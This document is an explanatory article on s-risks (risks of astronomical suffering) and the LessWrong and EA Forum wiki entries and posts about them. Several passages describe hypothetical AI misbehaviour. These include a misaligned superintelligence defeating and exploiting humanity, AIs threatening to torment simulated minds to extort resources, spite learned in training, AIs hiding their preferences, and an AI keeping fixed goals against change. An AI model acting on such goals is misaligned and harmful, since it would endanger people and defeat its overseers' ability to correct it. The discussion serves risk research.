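# The S-risk entries on LessWrong and the EA Forum: definitions, main arguments and criticisms

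## The two forum entries and what they count as an s-risk

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The term comes from writing about the far future, when humans or machines might settle space and the number of beings able to suffer might grow far beyond anything on Earth today. It grew out of an older term, existential risk (x-risk), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as a risk that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, criticizes this definition for grouping extinction with futures full of misery, and credits the essayist Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the separate term for suffering risks in 2013.

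Much of the discussion since then has taken place on two websites. LessWrong is a forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum, or EA Forum, is the discussion site of a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Each has its own wiki entry on s-risks.

On both sites, a wiki entry is also a tag that users attach to posts. Each site's s-risk page lists the tagged posts beneath the explanatory text, so it serves as both a short encyclopedia article and a reading list. According to the EA Forum's guide for wiki contributors, LessWrong came up with this arrangement and the EA Forum adopted it.

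Under the rules in LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, any user can edit an entry and apply its tag to any post, including other people's. Users then vote on how relevant the tag is to the post, and votes from users with more karma (reputation points from other users' votes) count for more. A post keeps the tag as long as its relevance votes add up to more than zero, and the total determines where it appears in the list by default. LessWrong's staff can overrule users on any of these decisions. The EA Forum also lets anyone with an account edit entries, and administrators review new ones. Under the EA Forum's draft guidelines, one paragraph, or about five sentences, mainly on the topic is enough to tag a post, even if it is in the comments.

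### Two texts and their age

LessWrong and the EA Forum have separate entries on s-risks. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* consists of six short paragraphs and a table. It also appears on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. A user called eFish made the last edit on 25 April 2021. The EA Forum's *S-risk* is much shorter, with one sentence of definition, one of evaluation and a list of further reading. A user called Pablo made the last edit on 16 June 2022. The EA Forum's definition and evaluation were unchanged as of October 2026, and LessWrong's wording was unchanged as of December 2026.

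Both entries are dated. LessWrong's entry credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research group in California, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford, with a smaller amount of work on preventing s-risks. The university closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. The sentence is still true of the past, but a newcomer would think the institute still exists.

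The EA Forum's evaluation is based entirely on a 2022 rating by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours called s-risks a "potential highest priority area", one that might rank among the top global problems after closer study. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) lists s-risks among the "emerging priorities", which the organisation considers more speculative for now but possibly critical as AI develops. They were still in that group on its website in November 2026. The organisation's profile of the subject, *'S-risks'*, has the weaker label "Sometimes recommended" and puts the number of people working explicitly on s-risks at fewer than 50 worldwide.

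Two organisations do much of that work. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity, focuses on s-risks that could arise from the development of AI, and also makes grants and runs courses. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) studies the ethical views that would give s-risks more weight and practical ways to reduce s-risks. CLR used to be called the Foundational Research Institute. LessWrong's *Suffering risk*, an older wiki page, lists it under that name as the only effective altruism organisation with s-risks as its main focus. Later editors changed the name and then added CRS.

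### Extinction and suffering in one table

People often use "existential risk" as if it meant extinction. The LessWrong entry distinguishes extinction from suffering with a two-by-two table. Every example in the table involves a misaligned AGI, an artificial general intelligence that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

| | Extinction risk | Non-extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Suffering risk** | The AGI wipes out humans and simulates many suffering alien civilisations. | The AGI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering. |
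| **Non-suffering risk** | The AGI wipes out humans. | The AGI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth without immense suffering. |

The simulated aliens are the most instructive example because they show that human extinction would not rule out astronomical suffering. The machine that killed everyone would still be running and might create new minds for its own purposes. Extinction without such minds destroys humanity's potential but leaves nobody to suffer. The "pets" scenario is an existential catastrophe only because humans never fulfil their potential.

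The remaining cell was clearer in an earlier version, where the AGI filled the universe with unhappy *human* experiences, so the example clearly belonged under non-extinction. An editor later removed the word "human", and the current wording could also describe a universe with no humans in it.

The table also has a larger gap, because it sorts only existential risks and so has no place for an s-risk that is not one. According to the entry, no such s-risk exists, since s-risks "are an example of existential risk". The older wiki page applied this description only to *many* s-risks, which is more accurate, as an example from Althaus and Gloor shows. They imagine a future with 10^35 happy individuals and an event that adds 10^25 unhappy ones, so that there are ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. They call the event an s-risk but not an x-risk, since humanity has reached its potential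 or something very near it. They concede in a footnote that the future would be better still if the 10^25 were happy too, so some potential is lost in a weak sense.

Max Daniel, then at the Foundational Research Institute, raised a similar case in his talk *S-risks* (2017). He presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risk, but the published text allows for exceptions and gives the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Anyone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say that humanity had fulfilled its potential in that universe. In *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), the forum user MichaelA says it is a mistake to treat s-risks either as wholly distinct from existential risks or as a subset of them. How far the two overlap depends on one's values. Under an ethical view that gives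 enough priority to suffering, any future in which suffering is not almost completely eradicated might count as an existential catastrophe, in which case every s-risk would also be an existential risk.

### Fates worse than death

A related term, hyperexistential risk, has the same problem. Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), applied it to any AGI that would cause something worse than a swift death for all humans and a universe turned into paperclips. Paperclips are the stock example of a worthless goal, so the comparison is with a dead universe. The EA Forum's separate entry for the idea, *Hellish existential catastrophe*, is stricter and requires that the catastrophe both destroy humanity's long-term potential and create negative value on an astronomical scale.

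LessWrong's editors have reversed their answer on whether every s-risk is hyperexistential, and the Alignment Forum's revision history preserves both versions. In the earlier version, they wrote that it was "clear" that some s-risks are not, because a universe tiled with "mildly unhappy experiences" would be an s-risk but very likely no worse than death. In the current version, they describe a universe tiled with "experiences of severe suffering" and write that "arguably all" s-risks are hyperexistential. They also changed the definition at the top of the entry from the creation of "suffering" to the creation of "intense suffering".

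Those few words reverse the claim without any new evidence about the future. The old definition required only a large quantity of suffering, so enough slightly gloomy lives counted as an s-risk. Such lives no longer qualify under the new definition, which removes the old counterexample.

The new claim is also weaker than it looks. The entry supports it with a universe that contains nothing but severe suffering, which most people would agree is worse than a dead one, but the definition also covers futures that contain happiness. Even if the 10^25 beings in Althaus and Gloor's example suffer intensely, they share the future with 10^35 happy ones, and many people would prefer that future to a dead universe. For those people it is an s-risk but not a hyperexistential one. The earlier editors had said the same, though for a different reason.

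### How much suffering is enough

Two thresholds are in use. LessWrong's entry uses an Earth-history threshold, under which an s-risk involves suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Daniel used the same threshold in his talk. He started from Bostrom's map of risks, which plots them by scope (the number of individuals affected) and severity (how bad the outcome is for each of them). S-risks are at the high end of both. Daniel described them as roughly as severe as factory farming but larger in scope.

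CLR has since replaced this with a relative threshold. It now defines an s-risk as a risk of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significant means "significant relative to expected future suffering". Expected future suffering is the average amount of suffering across possible futures, weighted by the probability of each. CLR counts only "action-relevant" suffering, reasoning that the suffering people can influence may turn out to be tiny next to the suffering they cannot. The EA Forum's entry has no threshold beyond the phrase "an astronomical scale".

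Gloor gave two reasons for the change in a comment under MichaelA's post. Under the old definition, a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches could count as an s-risk, and many readers found this off-putting because it seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent the utopia. Gloor also worried that if the term covered things too small to be a practical priority even for people strongly focused on suffering, readers would conclude that s-risks in general do not matter much.

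The case of the 10^25 unhappy beings shows how much the thresholds differ. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, so if only humans count, the event exceeds the Earth-history threshold by fourteen orders of magnitude. The margin is less certain if the baseline includes every fish and insect that ever lived, and LessWrong's definition doesn't specify whether it does. The definition also requires intense suffering, whereas Althaus and Gloor describe the beings only as "unhappy". Most readers would probably still count the event as an s-risk under this definition.

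The relative threshold can't be applied to the example as it stands, because the number of happy beings is irrelevant and the example gives no figure for expected suffering. However, Althaus and Gloor's own remarks suggest an estimate that counts against their example. They report that some prominent effective altruists expect future happiness to exceed future suffering by a million to one, a ratio they consider far too high. Even at that ratio, if the future holds about 10^35 happy beings in expectation, it also holds 10^29 unhappy ones, counting each happy and each unhappy life as equal in strength. The event's 10^25 would then be a ten-thousandth of expected suffering. With a more pessimistic ratio, such as Althaus and Gloor's, the share would be even smaller. It could be larger if most of the expected suffering is beyond anyone's influence, since CLR excludes that part. The example was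 probably written with an older definition in mind, since the paper dates from 2016 and, according to MichaelA, CLR was still using the Earth-history definition in December 2019.

A reader raised another hard case on LessWrong, in the comments under the preface to CLR's research agenda. In his scenario, a slightly more competent humanity settles many planets and turns each into a near-duplicate of Earth, with about as much suffering as Earth has now. With enough planets, the total would easily pass the Earth-history threshold. The reader was not convinced that such a future falls below an acceptable standard, though he could see how someone with a dark enough view of present life might think so. He added that clear examples of s-risks were easy to produce but the boundary was hard to find, which made it hard to tell how far the concept should shape research. The agenda's author replied that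 the definition was under review, and later posted the relative definition in the thread.

The new definition does not settle the matter, because whether a future counts as an s-risk can depend on how likely other futures are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each Earth-like planet contains one unit of suffering, and that there is a 90 per cent chance of a thousand such planets and a 10 per cent chance of extinction with no suffering afterwards. Expected suffering is 900 units, so the future with a thousand planets exceeds it and is an s-risk. Now suppose the chance of extinction is 9 per cent and there is a 1 per cent chance of a future with a billion units. Expected suffering rises to about ten million units. The thousand planets contain one ten-thousandth of that, so they no longer count as an s-risk, even though life on them is the same.

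The relative threshold only partly answers the reader. It keeps attention on the outcomes that matter most to the total, which is what a research group needs from a definition. But it gives no figure for "significant", and two people who agree on every detail of a future can disagree about whether it is an s-risk because they differ on how likely some *other* future is. LessWrong's addition of the word "intense" does no better. It excludes the headaches but not the copies of Earth, because Earth today contains a great deal of intense suffering and its copies would too.

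How likely s-risks appear to be also depends on the definition, so a probability means little unless its author states which definition they are using. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will hold at least some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen. But people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than human extinction, and 80,000 Hours guesses that the probability of those is "very low, much lower than risks of human extinction".

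### What the tag has gathered

In April 2026, LessWrong's list had 63 posts and the EA Forum's had 145. About fifteen were on both lists, including Tobias Baumann's announcement of his book on s-risks and a long essay on ideological fanaticism.

CLR features prominently in both lists. On LessWrong, Jesse Clifton of CLR wrote six of the 63 posts, five of them instalments of the research agenda, and Tristan Cook posted three of the charity's notices. Two other items link to papers or talks on the old Foundational Research Institute site. On the EA Forum, CLR's account posted seven of the 145 items, the independent researcher Jim Buhler wrote another seven, and Baumann, who writes for CRS, posted five. Roughly twenty of the 145 are course announcements, job advertisements, annual reviews, appeals for donations and similar notices from CLR, CRS and related bodies. The EA Forum's list also has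 much more about animals, including posts on farming in the far future and on wild-animal suffering.

Judging by users' votes, the posts vary a good deal in quality. Eleven of the 63 posts under LessWrong's entry have a score of one, and four of those are near-identical pieces on whether extreme pain destroys consciousness.

The top scores also need to be read with some care, because users vote on the whole post and not just the part about s-risks. LessWrong's highest-rated item, at 644 points, is "The Waluigi Effect", Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay on how training a chatbot to play one character can make the opposite character easier to bring out. It mentions s-risks only briefly. The next highest are "The case against AI alignment" (128), a post on making AIs less likely to be spiteful (118) and the fanaticism essay (99). On the EA Forum, the highest-rated posts are David Althaus's post on malevolent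 actors (353), Baumann's book announcement (294), the fanaticism essay (204) and "Where I Am Donating in 2024" (181), a long account of one donor's decisions across many causes.

Relevance voting is meant to address this problem. As a commenter explained in *What norms about tagging should the EA Forum have*, a popular post with little bearing on a topic can keep its tag and still rank low. "The Waluigi Effect" ranked 42nd on LessWrong's list, and the donation post ranked 107th on the EA Forum's. The first post on the EA Forum's list was CLR's beginner's guide to reducing s-risks, which had 130 points.

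## How the posts say such suffering could come about

Writers on s-risks usually sort them by cause. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) calls an s-risk incidental if the suffering is a side effect of somebody pursuing another goal, agential if somebody causes it on purpose, and natural if no powerful agent is involved. CLR's introduction, Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, uses the same three classes and describes more of the steps that could lead to each.

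Baumann offers his scenarios as informed guesses. He thinks all of them together might cover only a small fraction of s-risks, because future risks are hard to foresee, as the atomic bomb was for people in the Middle Ages. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the chance of some s-risk occurring may be non-negligible even if each scenario is highly unlikely. This argument holds only if there are many scenarios and they don't all fail for the same reason. But many of them assume that computers can host minds that feel. If computers can't, most of the scenarios about simulations and digital workers are ruled out, and DiGiovanni acknowledges that digital suffering is philosophically controversial.

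### Side effects and suffering in nature

Factory farming is the usual model for incidental s-risks. The cheapest way to meet demand for animal products makes the animals miserable, though nobody sets out to hurt them. Baumann considers factory farming itself too small in scale to be an s-risk.

A digital version would require a future civilisation to run its economy on minds complex enough to feel. The work would have to hurt them, and their owners would have to be indifferent or unwilling to pay for prevention. Baumann thinks the work might hurt because evolution uses pain. Learning may be more efficient with negative rewards as well as positive ones, and advanced reinforcement learners (programs that learn by trial and reward) might be able to suffer. The claim that the work would hurt is the weakest step in the argument, because in many standard learning problems adding the same amount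 to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so a negative number in the program cannot by itself be what hurts. DiGiovanni leaves open how hard it would be to design workers that suffer little or not at all. If it is very easy, he thinks an s-risk of this kind is unlikely by default.

Simulations are a second route. An advanced civilisation might simulate the evolution of many kinds of life to predict how other civilisations would behave before meeting them. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain sentient creatures, generations of them would go through predation, hunger and disease. DiGiovanni suggests that whoever ran the simulations might leave the suffering in to keep the simulations accurate or to save effort. Baumann adds entertainment as a motive, pointing to gladiator fights and public executions.

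The argument assumes that good predictions need such detailed simulations, which is doubtful because an intelligence able to build them might also find a shortcut that leaves out the creatures' experiences. The simulations would also have to continue on a vast scale, and Bostrom has suggested that a machine would discard them once it had the information it needed. Lukas Gloor replies that an AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as protecting a single paperclip, would have plenty of computing power left over for simulations.

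Future people might also spread wildlife, either by making other planets habitable or by sending living organisms to them. If nobody protected the animals that evolved there, each planet would on average repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. But DiGiovanni thinks the incentives to create biological life in the far future might be relatively weak, though people who value undisturbed nature for its own sake would not accept digital minds as a substitute. If people sent only microbes, animals would also take a long time to evolve, since they took roughly three billion years to appear on Earth.

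In the LessWrong post *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* (March 2026), Ihor Kendiukhov considers only cases in which an artificial superintelligence (ASI) turns against humanity and wins. He argues that the weaker the ASI is when it turns, the more suffering it probably causes. A very strong ASI might kill everyone within hours or days, whereas a weaker one would have to fight a long war with cruder methods. The weaker one might also need people afterwards, as labour or research material, just as humans farm animals because they cannot yet make the same products as cheaply from scratch. Kendiukhov concludes that suffering peaks in a "dangerous middle zone" of capability, so delaying an alignment failure would be worthwhile even if the failure were certain.

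Kendiukhov's main reservation is that a weak AI's failed rebellion might serve as a warning shot, frightening people into preventing later ones. He does not estimate how likely people are to act on the warning. A commenter raised the case of an AI that prefers humans to suffer. The reply was that a weak ASI would develop into a strong one anyway, so the transition would be more or less negligible. But that reply also weakens the original argument, because an ASI that soon becomes strong soon stops needing people, which makes the period of exploitation short. A few billion people suffering for a few years would be an unprecedented horror, but far short of astronomical in scale. To reach that scale, the ASI would have to stay weak for a very long time or breed humans in enormous numbers. Kendiukhov also concedes in a footnote that the artificial substitutes a stronger ASI built might be sentient.

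Natural s-risks could come about if many other planets had sentient animals and nobody was willing or able to help them. DiGiovanni notes that the Milky Way may have billions of planets capable of sustaining life. He adds that a spacefaring civilisation might leave alien animals alone because it was indifferent, had other priorities, or feared making things worse. Baumann worries less about natural s-risks than about the other two kinds. Nobody has observed life beyond Earth, and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on this scale.

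### Cruel and fanatical rulers

Agential s-risks require somebody who wants others to suffer or is prepared to make them suffer. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann discuss malevolent people, defining malevolence by four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits tend to occur together, so sadists are more likely than other people to seek power and to be good at manipulation. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that people with such traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, and they discuss Hitler, Stalin and Mao at length.

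In "Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors", David Althaus and Tobias Baumann acknowledge that political instability or extremist ideology might explain past atrocities better than leaders' personalities do. Historians may also look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good. As evidence that personality matters, they cite autocrats with comparatively beneficial policies, such as Atatürk, Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, and a study in which US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. They are "only somewhat confident" that malevolent leaders worsen broad risk factors such as war and totalitarianism.

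In their worst scenario, a dictator like Hitler or Stalin obtains an obedient AGI and the technology to copy a mind onto a computer, and so rules forever with nobody left to restrain him. He would have to win control of the world, keep it, and want victims in astronomical numbers, which is the least certain of the three conditions. In a LessWrong discussion in 2025, a commenter hoped that even a modestly sadistic ruler might confine his cruelty to a few personal enemies when giving everyone else a good life would take almost no resources, but warned against relying on this.

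*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (February 2026), by Althaus and his co-authors, considers fanatics, who could have a very large number of enemies. It defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. By their count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The exceptions are Leopold II's Congo, where they see greed as the main cause, and the First World War. The ten atrocities account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in the 116 episodes of mass killing that each had more than 100,000 deaths. The authors made the classifications themselves, note that they "aren't historians", and accept that every case had several causes.

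Deaths are an imperfect guide to s-risks, because a killer may not want his victims to suffer for long. The essay's survey of 1,084 people is more relevant. Respondents counted as extreme if they said that people should create hell if it did not exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14 per cent did so in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. If the six national samples were about equal in size, each had some 180 people, and the lower figures represent only 20 to 25 respondents per country. The answers also had no consequences for the people who gave them. Still, the survey suggests that the wish for eternal punishment extends beyond a few sadists.

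A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the essay objected that confident liberal or technocratic worldviews can be dangerous too. The commenter cited the killing of between 500,000 and one million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. The authors attribute less than 3 per cent of deaths from mass violence to democracies, but that figure depends on whether one attributes a massacre only to the killers' government or also to its foreign backers.

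Both works propose remedies. Althaus and Baumann want psychologists to develop tests of malevolence that a clever subject cannot cheat, to screen candidates for the most powerful positions. They also discuss selecting against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies if people ever genetically enhance intelligence, but warn strongly about unintended harm. The EA Forum's entry *Risks from malevolent actors* also mentions their proposal to screen the first people whose brains are to be emulated on computers. The fanaticism essay recommends protecting liberal democracy and reducing polarisation, but its authors expect more from measures concerning AI: controlling access to computing power, securing AI companies against theft, and preventing coups that use AI. They think an AI that faithfully obeys a fanatic is more likely to cause the worst futures than one that obeys nobody.

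### Why an AI would torment rather than kill

A general objection to the scenarios without a cruel human in charge is that most goals an AI could have would leave it indifferent to suffering. Such an AI might kill everyone because people were in its way or made of useful atoms, but it would gain nothing by keeping them alive in pain. DiGiovanni accepts this for most failures of alignment. A commenter on a 2023 LessWrong thread about "AI hell" likewise argued that few values would lead a powerful machine to keep humans around for very long if it pursued them to the extreme.

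The 2025 discussion puts the objection in numbers. If a goal involving conscious human minds takes 200 more bits to specify than a simple one, and each bit is like a coin toss, the chance of hitting on that goal is 2^-200, or less than one in 10^60. The author thought 200 bits was probably an underestimate. Another participant pointed out that developers do not choose goals at random, but train AIs on human language and try to give them goals that concern people. The author replied that a failed attempt might still produce something like "molecular smiley faces", a stock example in which a machine told to make people smile fills the universe with tiny smiling shapes, and nobody suffers. Training on human material makes a goal that involves people more likely, but those people would not necessarily be conscious or unhappy.

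The objection would not apply to a spiteful agent, which values harm to others for its own sake. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), a LessWrong post, Nicolas Macé and colleagues consider how an AI could become spiteful. It might copy spite from human behaviour in its training data, or spite might help it to succeed in training. The second mechanism resembles one in evolution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two programs compete and the training process keeps whichever has the higher score. If a program makes a move that lowers its own score by one point and its rival's by three, both lose points, but it gains two points relative to its rival. Repeated selection of this kind favours programs that hurt their rivals.

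For an s-risk to follow, developers would have to train powerful AIs in contests where relative success counts. The habit of hurting rivals would then have to become a lasting preference that applied outside those contests and survived later training. This second step is the least supported, since an AI could equally learn to hurt rivals only when that helps it win. DiGiovanni cites the vengeful messages of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as an example of imitation. They show that a model can reproduce the language of revenge, but not that it would pursue revenge to the detriment of its other aims.

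### Threats between AIs

An AI might also cause suffering it does not want. If one AI cares about people and another doesn't, the second could threaten to create minds and torment them unless the first hands over resources. The second AI doesn't need to carry out the threat if it works, so the danger is that the first AI refuses and the second follows through.

Failed threats are puzzling if both sides are rational. Fighting destroys things that each side values, so there should be some division of the spoils that both prefer to a fight. The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard explanations in 1995, in a paper about wars between states, and DiGiovanni expects them to apply to AIs that behave as rational players:

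- Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. One may then reject a demand in the belief that the other is bluffing.
- Neither side can be sure that the other will keep an agreement, especially if the balance of power is about to shift. A party that expects to be weaker tomorrow may prefer to fight today.
- The thing in dispute may be impossible to divide, and the parties may have no way to compensate whoever goes without it.

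Commitments can make the first problem worse. An AI might bind itself to carry out its threats so that others take them seriously, while its target binds itself never to give in. If each does so before learning of the other's commitment, the AI inflicts the threatened suffering, though both regret it. Althaus and his co-authors say fanatics would also bargain poorly because they treat some values as beyond compromise, overrate their own chances, and may even welcome a fight.

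Dawn Drescher bases her estimate of s-risk on conflicts of this kind. In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* (2023), she guesses that there is a 90 per cent chance that several powerful AIs will emerge at about the same time, and that s-risks are 1 to 10 per cent as likely as that. Her overall guess is a 0.1 to 10 per cent chance of an s-risk between then and shortly after the first superintelligence. Most of the uncertainty is in the second figure, which she bases on intuition rather than calculation. She reasons that one failure of coordination can be enough to start a war, and that an AI with a hundredth of the others' power might cause it.

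Others on the two LessWrong threads disagreed about how likely such threats are. A commenter under Drescher's post expected a well-designed AI to refuse all blackmail, so that nobody would gain by threatening it. In the other thread, a participant in 2025 thought blackmail likely in a world with ten to a hundred AIs, and suggested that AIs might hide their real preferences to avoid becoming targets. The original poster replied that the blackmailer might have to prove that its simulated victims could feel anything, which would require first solving the problem of consciousness.

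The chain is weakest where it requires superintelligent parties to remain as bad at reaching agreements as human governments are. A comment under Drescher's post gives the example of escrow, in which a neutral party holds the goods until both sides have delivered. This can let two people who distrust each other trade when they might otherwise fight. AIs may be able to build better mechanisms, such as letting rivals inspect their code, and CLR aims to supply some through its research on bargaining. These mechanisms don't help much against a party that has committed itself before negotiations begin.

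### Near misses

The indifference objection is weakest when developers almost succeed at alignment. To make an AI care about human welfare, they have to make suffering matter to its decisions, and a small error could then make it seek suffering instead of avoiding it. One LessWrong commenter pictured the possible AIs as a landscape with a broad plain of machines that simply kill everyone, a sharp peak where alignment succeeds, and a pit around the peak that is far deeper than the plain.

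In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues reported a harmless accident of this type at OpenAI. They were fine-tuning a language model, GPT-2, to write text that people rated highly. The training rewarded high predicted ratings and penalised drift away from ordinary language. The net effect of a bug was to reverse the reward but keep the penalty, so the model learned to write badly rated text in fluent English. If the penalty had been reversed too, the model would have produced gibberish. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

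In June 2020 the LessWrong user Anirandis asked in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* how likely a bug of this sort in an AGI was to cause such a catastrophe. One commenter put the chance near zero, because everything except the reversed sign would have to work almost perfectly. If the AI had a poor description of human welfare, reversing it would only lead the AI to use people as fuel and building material. A second commenter considered an AI that starts with no knowledge and is trained on the reverse of its intended goal, and guessed a chance of less than one in a million that it would kill everyone before anybody noticed, because it would most likely fail to learn at all and its developers could switch it off. A third would have guessed about one in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, but lowered this tenfold after reading the argument. This commenter still worried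 about negligence and about AIs that learn faster than expected, and noted that the error had already happened once at a major AI company.

These guesses are for different events. The lowest, one in a million, is for an AI that begins as a blank slate. The person who made that guess thought a sign error more plausible in a system that was already capable when it received its goal and that took the goal literally. GPT-2 was not a blank slate when the bug occurred, and today's leading models also learn a great deal before developers train them on ratings and rewards, so the lowest guess is less reassuring than it looks. However, these models do not receive a complete goal as a line of code, and testers would be unlikely to miss one that suddenly behaved as badly as possible.

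That September, Anirandis asked about a safeguard that Yudkowsky had discussed. In this safeguard, the AI maximises V + W, where V stands for human values and W is a hugely negative term that applies only if some worthless object exists. The AI therefore avoids making the object. If a bug reverses the whole sum, the AI can do best by filling the universe with worthless objects, and it has no need to torment anyone. Yudkowsky wrote that this simple version would not work and went on to refine it. Anirandis also pointed out that if the error reverses V alone, the AI maximises −V + W and the danger returns.

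A near miss can also happen without a reversed sign. DiGiovanni, following Bostrom, describes an AI that cares about sentient minds but has a flawed idea of happiness, so it creates as many minds as it can in a state that is really suffering. Such an AI would have to recognise minds correctly but misjudge how they feel, which seems odd for a superintelligence, since avoiding pain is among the most basic human values. But an AI can understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue the flawed version that training gave it. It might also have to judge the feelings of digital minds very unlike human ones, and its developers could not have supplied the right answers for those.

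## Why the authors give s-risks priority, and the objections

DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but he argues that they could still be a top priority. His argument has three premises. The first is that people should focus on the long-term future, because most of the beings who matter morally will live then and present actions can predictably help them. The second is that reducing intense suffering should be among the main aims of that work. The third is that the most effective way to reduce such suffering is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes.

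### The long term and its worst cases

An obvious difficulty for the first premise, known as longtermism, is that the effects of most actions become impossible to trace after a few decades. DiGiovanni responds by looking for persistent states, which are conditions of the world that last for a very long time once they begin. Someone who can make a safer persistent state more likely than a dangerous one has to foresee only the next few decades, because the effects last as long as the state does. His main example is a powerful AI with fixed goals. Such an AI would judge any plan to change its goals by its existing goals, so it would usually keep them.

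On the third premise, DiGiovanni thinks that preventing the worst futures, so that a typical one happens instead, could prevent many times more suffering than removing the suffering from a typical future. One reason is that future people will probably deal with familiar problems such as poverty and congenital disease without our help. The other is that, even if they don't, the suffering that exists now is small compared with what a civilisation spread across many star systems could create.

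The first reason is the shakier one. DiGiovanni supports it by citing long-run improvements in human health and life satisfaction, and people's growing concern for other sentient beings. But by his own figures, the number of land animals killed for meat each year has risen from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion. He hopes cultivated meat will end the demand for farmed meat. There is also a tension, because people willing and able to abolish ordinary suffering would presumably prevent most s-risks too. The remaining risks would be mainly those in which such people had lost control.

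The premise also requires that a few causes account for much of future suffering, and that people alive today can influence those causes. DiGiovanni compares this with mental health. If most mental illness had a single root cause, a campaigner could target that cause, but if it has hundreds, the campaigner has to choose among many separate treatments.

### Views that give suffering extra weight

The second premise draws on suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give reducing suffering special priority. On weighted views, happiness can make up for suffering, but it takes a lot of happiness. DiGiovanni gives the example of two people considering an act that would cause one more case of kidney stones and a thousand more experiences of falling in love. If only one of them refuses, that person has the more suffering-focused view. He defines "suffering-focused" by comparison because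 suffering and happiness have no agreed common unit.

On lexical views, reducing severe suffering takes priority over everything else, and other considerations matter only when two outcomes contain the same amount of it. DiGiovanni gives negative utilitarianism as an example.

A third position, the Asymmetry, holds that it is bad to create someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create someone whose life contains more happiness than suffering. Someone who accepts this can still care as much about making existing people happy as about relieving their pain, but loses most of the reason to want an enormous happy population in the far future.

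DiGiovanni also offers reasons for people who reject all three. Someone unsure which moral view is right might favour actions that most views approve of, and there is much more agreement that severe suffering is bad than about what makes a future good. Few people work on s-risks, so the best opportunities may still be open. He cautions, though, that people often have other reasons for doing work that would reduce s-risks. For example, those who try to reduce political polarisation mostly want better government.

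### How much weight is enough

A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, might accept all of this and still prefer to prevent extinction. The choice then depends partly on numbers. Work on s-risks does more good than work on extinction when

w × Δp(s) × D > Δp(e) × V

Here w is the extra weight on suffering, Δp(s) and Δp(e) are how much the same effort would reduce the probability of an s-risk and of extinction, D is the suffering avoided, and V is the value of humanity's survival.

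Suppose, using invented figures, that a donation could cut the chance of extinction by one in a million (10^-6) or the chance of an s-risk by one in a hundred million (10^-8), and that D equals V. Funding work on s-risks is then the better choice only if w is more than 100.

This calculation holds V fixed, which overstates the value of preventing extinction. If humanity survives, the future will contain some suffering, and a person who gives suffering more weight must also apply that weight here. Suppose survival brings one unit of happiness and an amount of suffering S, so that V = 1 − wS, while D stays at one unit. The condition becomes w > 100 / (1 + 100S).

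| Suffering in surviving futures (S) | S-risk work wins if w is above | Survival has no net value at w = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | never |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | about 9 | 10 |

For example, S would be 0.01 if survival carried a 1 per cent chance of the s-risk and involved no other suffering. Even that small amount halves the weight that s-risk work needs. Above the weight in the last column, V is negative, and on these assumptions preventing extinction would do more harm than good.

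The other moral views change different parts of the formula. A lexical view makes w infinite for severe suffering, so even the smallest reduction in an s-risk takes priority. The Asymmetry instead lowers V, because future happy lives no longer add to it while miserable ones still subtract from it. The formula also treats extinction as the end of all value and suffering. That may be right for an asteroid, but an AI that killed everyone could still cause suffering afterwards, and V would then be the difference in value between humanity's future and the AI's.

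### Whether good futures are likelier

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018) that people try to bring about good futures and hardly anyone tries to bring about terrible ones. DiGiovanni cites this objection and accepts it as a general reason to expect s-risks to be very improbable, along with the fact that nobody has direct evidence of one. He also notes that some decision theorists think it irrational to let a tiny chance of an immense harm outweigh a smaller but more likely one. He replies that the proposed causes of s-risks have historical precedents, such as slavery and war, and that technology could let people who merely tolerate suffering cause far more of it.

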